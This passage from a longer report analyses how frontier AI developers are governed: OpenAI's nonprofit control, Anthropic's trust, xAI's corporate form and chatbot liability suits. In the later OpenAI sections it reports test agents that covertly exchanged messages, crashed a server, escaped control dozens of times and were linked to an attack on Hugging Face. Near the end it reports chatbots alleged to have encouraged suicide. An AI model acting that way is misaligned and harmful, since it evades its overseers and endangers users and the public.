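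Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* says that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's social impact every year and the company to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's rule. But xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. A year later, Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the benefit form, so dropping it can't have hurt the company's reputation much.

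SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and kept it as a separate subsidiary, which was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits*, from NDTV, explains that this structure helps keep the subsidiary's legal liabilities away from its parent. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined group at $1.25 trillion. If a court upheld that separation after a catastrophe, victims could claim only against the subsidiary.

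Leaving the form is fairly easy in Delaware too. Until 2020, a company needed a supermajority of its stockholders to become a PBC or stop being one, and stockholders who objected could demand a court valuation of their shares. The state removed both rules to make the form more attractive.

### Do investors push companies away from social aims?

Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money within the rules and leave their owners to do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for charity, since a shareholder can give away a dollar as effectively as a company can. They reject it where the company causes a harm that its shareholders can't undo. If a shop sells high-capacity magazines to mass killers, its owners may do less good by spending the profit on gun control than by stopping the sales.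 The AI developer's precaution is an even clearer case, because no one else can take it.

In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more profit but does damage *d* to outsiders. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight λ, between 0 and 1, will vote for the clean action if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λ*d*,

where π is profit. In the worked example the developer earns $6.5 billion with the precaution and $9 billion without it, and *d* is the $9.5 billion of unpaid harm that the precaution prevents. A shareholder would vote for it if λ is above 2.5/9.5, or about 26%. Shareholders don't need to be saints, but they do need to care about strangers at least a quarter as much as about their own money.

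But investors with such values may not act on them in the market. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for harm only when they have a say in it, so investors will pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen the dirty action. A bidder who planned to skip the precaution could then pay up to $2.5 billion more for the developer than its careful owners thought it was worth. Each small shareholder might sell, knowing that one sale won't decide the outcome. Someone who bought a careless developer to reform it would lose $2.5 billion, while most of the benefit went to other people. In an earlier draft, *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), Hart and Zingales warned that public companies may therefore behave less ethically over time.

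Few bidders could afford a company worth $1 trillion, so a frontier developer is probably more likely to lose control of its board when it needs to raise money than in a takeover. MPower's lenders gained the right to name a majority of its directors because it was running out of cash. Being free to refuse a high bid does little to protect a board that can't pay the company's bills, and frontier developers have committed to spending enormous sums on computing power.

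The drift isn't inevitable. Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that shareholders have sometimes pressed companies to do things that may lower their market value. They want shareholders to vote on such policies, so that shareholders make the choice when they feel responsible for it. But most of the people whom a frontier model endangers own no shares in its developer and would have no vote.

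Shielding directors from investors makes them less accountable, because investors are often the only people who can remove them. Hart and Zingales call it a "legitimate worry" that directors may pursue their own interests and describe this as ethics, and the leaders who sold companies under constituency statutes did look after themselves. Sincere directors can be dangerous too. Kreps told Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really think their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure whether it is. A protected board that wrongly estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000 would refuse the precaution in good faith, and neither its shareholders nor the public could easily make it reconsider.

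## Has nonprofit control constrained OpenAI?

From 2015 to 2025, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and no investor could remove a director. The board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do) benefits all of humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter as saying "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The directors were better protected than those of an ordinary PBC, and in the worked example they could simply have ordered the $3 billion precaution. But when the board used its power against the chief executive in 2023, it had to give way within five days.

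### A charity that needed investors

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave the nonprofit $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the subsidiary's management. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. It also supplied the computing power but had no vote on the board.

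### Why the 2023 board could not use its power

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they did not need anyone else's approval. They were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

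But the board did not control the staff, money and computers that the company needed. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres OpenAI depended on. Within three days it had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale was in doubt without Altman.

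The directors could have held out, and Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But a collapse could not have made the public much safer, because most of the same people could have continued the work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any control. Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

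This episode is better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of how a dispute over safety would end. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors gave staff and investors very little explanation, which can't have helped them. A board that asked to delay a particular model by a few weeks, and could say what was wrong with it, would threaten staff and investors much less than one that fired a popular chief executive.

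### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a PBC run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

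The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities under state law, so they could challenge a deal that shortchanged the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This partly solves the bargaining problem from the first section, since a public official could negotiate on everyone's behalf.

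Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review of the restructuring in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to assess it. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has less power than before. The mission used to take priority over profit in everything the company did, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes this limit because it leaves out lobbying, for example. The Foundation also lost its right to govern AGI, although it can still block a release on safety grounds.

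### What the attorneys general secured

California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. Delaware secured nearly the same ones.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity after the restructuring. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have had to support it.

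On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Suppose the directors in the worked example counted only outsiders' $15 billion of benefits and outsiders' expected harm. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the release would be worth $15 billion − $20 billion = −$5 billion without the precaution and $15 billion − $10 billion = +$5 billion with it. The directors would require the precaution and then release the model, which is the best outcome for society.

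At a risk of 1 in 500, even a careful release would score 15 − 20 = −$5 billion, so the directors would block it. Society would gain $2 billion from that release, because the company's earnings of $7 billion, after the cost of the precaution, are also a social benefit. The rule can therefore make directors too cautious. In practice, they could still count earnings by arguing that the mission needs revenue.

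The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is barred from sitting on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The PBC also had to give the committee an effective contractual right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract.

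Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's directors had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction of its own power to appoint directors. This gives the state time to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum does not let it veto these decisions.

| Condition | Who carries it out | Who can enforce it |
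|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general, if its directors neglect their charitable duties |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The PBC's directors and the safety committee | The Foundation, by replacing PBC directors; California, if OpenAI breaches the memorandum |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee | The Foundation, under its contract with the PBC; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty |
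| A second director serves only the Foundation | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general |
| The state gets notice of major changes | The Foundation's board | The attorneys general |

California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to it, so employees, customers and people harmed by a model probably can't sue under it.

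### Musk's lawsuit left the main question open

Musk, as a donor, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He claimed that Altman and others had broken a charitable trust by using his gift to a nonprofit to build a commercial business. OpenAI replied that his donation gave him no right to control how it was later used, and that he had known about the move toward profit and not objected.

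The trial did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust or unjustly enriched itself. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required the nine jurors to decide first whether Musk had sued too late, and to skip those questions if he had. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found that he had. The cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict two days later.

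Musk promised to appeal. Because other parts of the case continue, he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Some months later she had not granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, and the judge has appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. If the parties settle, the courts may never decide in this case whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

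### Has the safety committee used its power?

The best evidence that nonprofit control has constrained OpenAI is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial, which Not For Private Gain (2026) cites in a review of OpenAI's first year under the conditions. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is more than the 2023 board achieved, and it fits the idea that a company will accept a delay more readily than the loss of its leader.

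But Kolter's account leaves out a lot, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee asked for the two delays. A week's wait for a test result would cost OpenAI little, whereas blocking the release in the worked example would cost the developer billions. It is also unclear whether the committee had a role in OpenAI's pauses in 2026. In an essay described by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI presents its September pause as the company's own decision, made even though pausing hurt it competitively.

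The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a possible gap in the committee's authority. OpenAI was testing the models involved, not releasing them, and the memorandum's description of the power to halt mentions only releases. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and its right of approval may well cover tests and training runs. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the contract.

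Someone could have intervened at several points. Not For Private Gain recounts that staff noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages as early as May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the security tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed that weekend. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. It has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

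The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". But under the memorandum, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors could therefore get the committee more staff if it is short of them.

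### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's directors may be reluctant to press the company because most of them also run it. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain says that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers.

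On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board and the safety committee. His appointment met the condition for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant director would be unlikely to choose him, though critics called the timing a public-relations move.

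That still leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. If the PBC's board rejected a costly precaution, the Foundation could overrule it only if some of those nine changed their minds or the group lost its majority. The memorandum requires the shared directors to have annual training in their duties to each board, but it does not remove the conflict.

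Some directors also have their own business interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo both hold shares. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to use the report to explain what the committee had done.

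### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

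An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He could have used the same laws against a developer not controlled by a nonprofit, so the case is weak evidence that the 2025 conditions work. Those conditions require senior PBC staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations. Yet his office needed subpoenas to investigate the attacks, and it complains that OpenAI answered them mostly with public material and redacted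 messages.

The state also has reasons to want OpenAI to grow. The memorandum commits the company to keeping its headquarters in California, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued the company and, unlike the directors in 2023, he did not need OpenAI's employees or investors to stay loyal to him.

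### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). By December it hoped to list in 2027. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, but had cut the size of the round and was missing its revenue targets. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and had about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade.

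A company in that position will need investors' goodwill for years, as it did in 2023. The safety committee could still halt a release, but a long halt might frighten the investors who pay for the computers. The Foundation also has a financial stake, including a right to extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this stake gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

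New shareholders can't take away the Foundation's power to appoint directors unless the Foundation agrees and gives California 21 days' notice. The committee's right of approval has less protection because it rests on a private contract between the Foundation and the PBC, whose boards share nine directors. The memorandum requires them only to send the state any material amendments to that contract and to warn it before materially changing the committee's authority.

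## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but choose some of its directors. They normally can't stop a release themselves. They have to work through the board, where they can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone else's consent.

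Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a PBC wasn't enough, because PBC status doesn't make directors answer to the public or give them the public's incentives. Anthropic wanted the trust to fill this gap when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

The purpose stated in Anthropic's charter gives the trustees little guidance. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions use the phrase "long term benefit of humanity". A director could cite either phrase to justify releasing a model because it might cure diseases or withholding it because it might cause a catastrophe.

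When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit reports. But a majority of Anthropic's directors could dismiss him, and its staff could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

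### Who the trustees are

The trust is meant to have five members. It had four in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined five days before Anthropic published its registration statement for the share offering.

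Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* explains. Neither the public nor any government has a say. The company could use the consultation to discourage the trustees from choosing someone likely to oppose it. Turnover has been fast for a body meant to focus on the long term. Two founding trustees left when Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined, and Cuéllar is not among the four trustees UA.News names.

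### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, separates votes from money.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the "Class T directors" but has no vote on general matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
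| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The filing's cover page says that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) accordingly reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, however, says that the trust elects only three directors on its own. Stockholders elect another three, so the co-founders decide those seats with their 50.1% of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which the co-founders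 are expected to control, according to the report.

These accounts are compatible, because the cover page says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors. But the seventh seat matters a lot to the trust's power, because if the trustees fell out with the co-founders, they could be sure of choosing only three directors, one short of a majority.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board, and controlled companies are exempt from Nasdaq's rule that nominating committees must be independent. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. The trust's formal majority has therefore helped an executive gain a say in choosing the director who would break a tie between directors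 chosen by the trust and those chosen by the founders.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders has been able to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a "failsafe". The required majority rises over time, because the commitment matters more as the technology grows more powerful.

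thezvi concluded from a close reading of the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The cover page doesn't list the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote, but overruling the trust is presumably one of them. Anthropic's employees would be able to vote rather than having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did before its board gave way.

Anthropic's employees might well side with the trustees, since many people join the company because they worry about AI. But employees also own shares, and a long delay to an important model could lower their value. Trustees who expected to lose such a vote might not press for a delay.

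The trust could become more powerful as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their Class F share will disappear, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company. The board will then also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. KSL adds that if the Class T share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

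### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic were the developer in the worked example and the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 500. The chief executive wants to release the model now, and the trustees want him to take the $3 billion precaution first.

The trustees might not find out in time, because under Anthropic's safety policy they are usually told only after the decision. In the exceptional case where the policy requires their approval, they could refuse, although the board could later rewrite the policy.

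Otherwise the trustees could call the directors the same day and ask them to intervene. The directors could refuse, even if the trust had elected them. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Boston 25 News that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors" or of the company's managers. But if four directors agreed with the trustees, they could order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him, as soon as the board could meet, perhaps within a day or two.

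If the trust's three directors supported the release, the trustees could replace them without asking any other stockholder. This would probably take days if the trustees had willing candidates and weeks if they had to find some, and the chief executive could release the model in the meantime. The three new directors would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director backed the chief executive, the nominating committee could refuse to remove that director.

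The co-founders could not dismiss the trust's three directors with their 50.1% alone. They would have to use the override, which on thezvi's reading requires the employees' support, and organising that vote would presumably take longer than holding a board meeting. The chief executive doesn't control the founders' vote. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven could outvote him. Public investors could do little, since even voting together they would have only 49.9%.

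The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a release that is due within days, unless most of the board already agrees with it. It could do more about a decision that takes months, such as a plan to train a much more dangerous model or to weaken the safety policy again. It would then have time to replace its directors, and the new ones would have time to persuade a fourth director.

### Has the trust used its powers?

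The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In a statement Anthropic published when two trustees left, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board. Hastings is now the lead independent director.

Neither that statement nor the press coverage of Anthropic's share offering describes a case where the trust removed a director or stopped a release. The trustees may have had more influence in private, since CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes that they also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Because this advice is private, outsiders can't tell whether it ever changed a decision that would have made the company money.

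### Protection from investors, or control by the founders?

The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from investors very well. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A reckless rival couldn't take over the company by offering public stockholders a high price, because only the founders could give it a majority of the general vote. Even then, the trust would still elect its directors.

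But this protection mostly benefits the founders, who have a lot of their own money at stake. Financial Express reports that each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. That is roughly 1.3% of the company if all potential shares are counted. In the worked example, the precaution costs shareholders $2.5 billion, so it would cost each founder about $34 million and the trustees nothing. Most of the founders' loss would fall on charities, because the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

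The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how many shares they own, so they could sell most of their stock and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Selling would leave them with less to gain from skipping a precaution, but only their fellow founders could overrule them on general matters. The public therefore relies on four of the seven founders to judge the risks correctly.

### Do the trustees know enough?

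thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports him. The prospectus promises trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four built a career in it. Stubbs comes closest to the technical work. He has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because models can give different answers to the same question. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, now has an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, on its safety committee.

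Trustees need less technical knowledge to choose directors than to judge a model, and they could compensate for what they lack by choosing directors who have it. At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry that has to prove its products safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI researcher, so both would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them about a model.

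### Could the trustees do too much?

Trustees with no money at stake could also be careless with other people's money. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* summarises a study of "self-appointed mission guardians", its researchers' term for people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. The study found that they had been used only once before OpenAI and Anthropic.

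When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling there conflicted with that mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

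The researchers see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, and think this danger explains why Anthropic let a large majority of investors overrule its trustees. Two cases are not much evidence, and a dispute over sales in Israel has little in common with a dispute over a dangerous model. Still, trustees who blocked a release could make things worse, for example if Anthropic's engineers left for a less careful developer. The override limits the damage bad trustees could do, but it also limits the good that careful trustees could do, because investors and staff have most reason to use it when caution is most expensive.

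### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing stockholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in what The Tech Portal calls the largest initial public offering on record. Six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares. Trading opened at $111.50. The banks that ran the sale also had an option to buy 147 million more shares, which would bring the public offering to $93.5 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

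Anthropic warned investors before they bought these shares that its mission might cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus's warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also says it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even if this hurts stockholders in the near term.

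These warnings would help Anthropic defend a costly precaution in court, because no investor could claim to have been misled, but they don't commit the company to taking one. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety, and takes it to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Neither the trust nor the public can enforce that promise, and the company has already replaced one written pledge to pause.

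About 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless the day before its shares began trading, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed, so the criticism doesn't seem to have made it expensive for Anthropic to raise capital.

The money should make a pause easier to afford for a while. The share sales added about $105 billion to the $131.8 billion Anthropic already had, and it has to pay $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments within 12 months. But those commitments total about $895 billion, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, will still depend on customers, lenders or new investors, and a long delay might frighten them.

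## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm?

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer, but unless they win or the company settles, they or their own insurers bear the loss. The worked example assumed that the developer would always have to pay for a catastrophe, up to its limit of $1 trillion. Under current law it might well pay less, because claimants have to prove several things that are unusually hard to prove about AI.

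### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). American judges sometimes decide what was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. By that test, the developer in the worked example would be negligent if it skipped the $3 billion precaution, which would have prevented $10 billion of expected harm.

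The victims could still lose on causation. They would have to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the catastrophe. Because the precaution only halves the risk, the chance that it would have done so is exactly 50% if nothing more is known about the accident, which isn't enough. The victims would need evidence of what went wrong inside the company, and the company would hold most of it. A developer confident of winning on this point would expect to make $10 billion by skipping the precaution and $7 billion by taking it.

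Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Under New Jersey's statute, which is typical, a claimant must prove that a product wasn't reasonably safe for its intended use because it was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings, according to National Law Review. The manufacturer can defend its design by showing that no practical and technically feasible alternative existed. Developers of frontier models could use this defense to bring back much of the argument about reasonable care, by saying that nobody knows how to build a model that never misbehaves.

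### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability law developed around physical goods, so AI companies can argue that software is a service and falls outside it. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging that Character Technologies' chatbot characters were responsible for her son's suicide. Her case was the first to test the argument that software is a service where a chatbot was blamed for a bodily injury, according to Loughran and Jones in *Artificial intelligence on trial*.

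In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Garcia had complained about design choices such as the lack of age verification, and the judge reasoned that these were part of a product, regardless of the ideas the chatbot expressed. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages as speech, but the judge declined to dismiss the claims on that ground.

Google said it didn't provide the chatbot. But Garcia alleged that the underlying language model was built at Google and that Google supplied the computing infrastructure. The judge found these allegations sufficient to treat Google as a possible maker of a defective component. This part of the ruling matters most to frontier developers, whose models run inside thousands of other companies' products.

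The ruling has limited force, however. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and a federal trial court applying Florida law doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

AI companies have made little use of Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for content someone else provides. Loughran and Jones contrast two social media cases. A New York appeals court applied the immunity to platforms whose algorithms had allegedly recommended racist content to the Buffalo mass shooter. A North Carolina court refused to apply it to TikTok, because the state's complaint was about an addictive design. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer would have trouble arguing that someone else provided them. The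 immunity may matter more where an AI system only passes on what users have written.

### The families suing OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises claims that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave them information about how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases.

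Four of those families also claim negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law counts as failing to take care. They say OpenAI violated California's ban on aiding or encouraging suicide. If a court agrees, they won't need to prove what a reasonable AI developer would have done.

Relatives have kept filing suits. The parents of 19-year-old Sam Nelson say ChatGPT coached him to take a fatal combination of substances, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The coordinated cases are still pending. Families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families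 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

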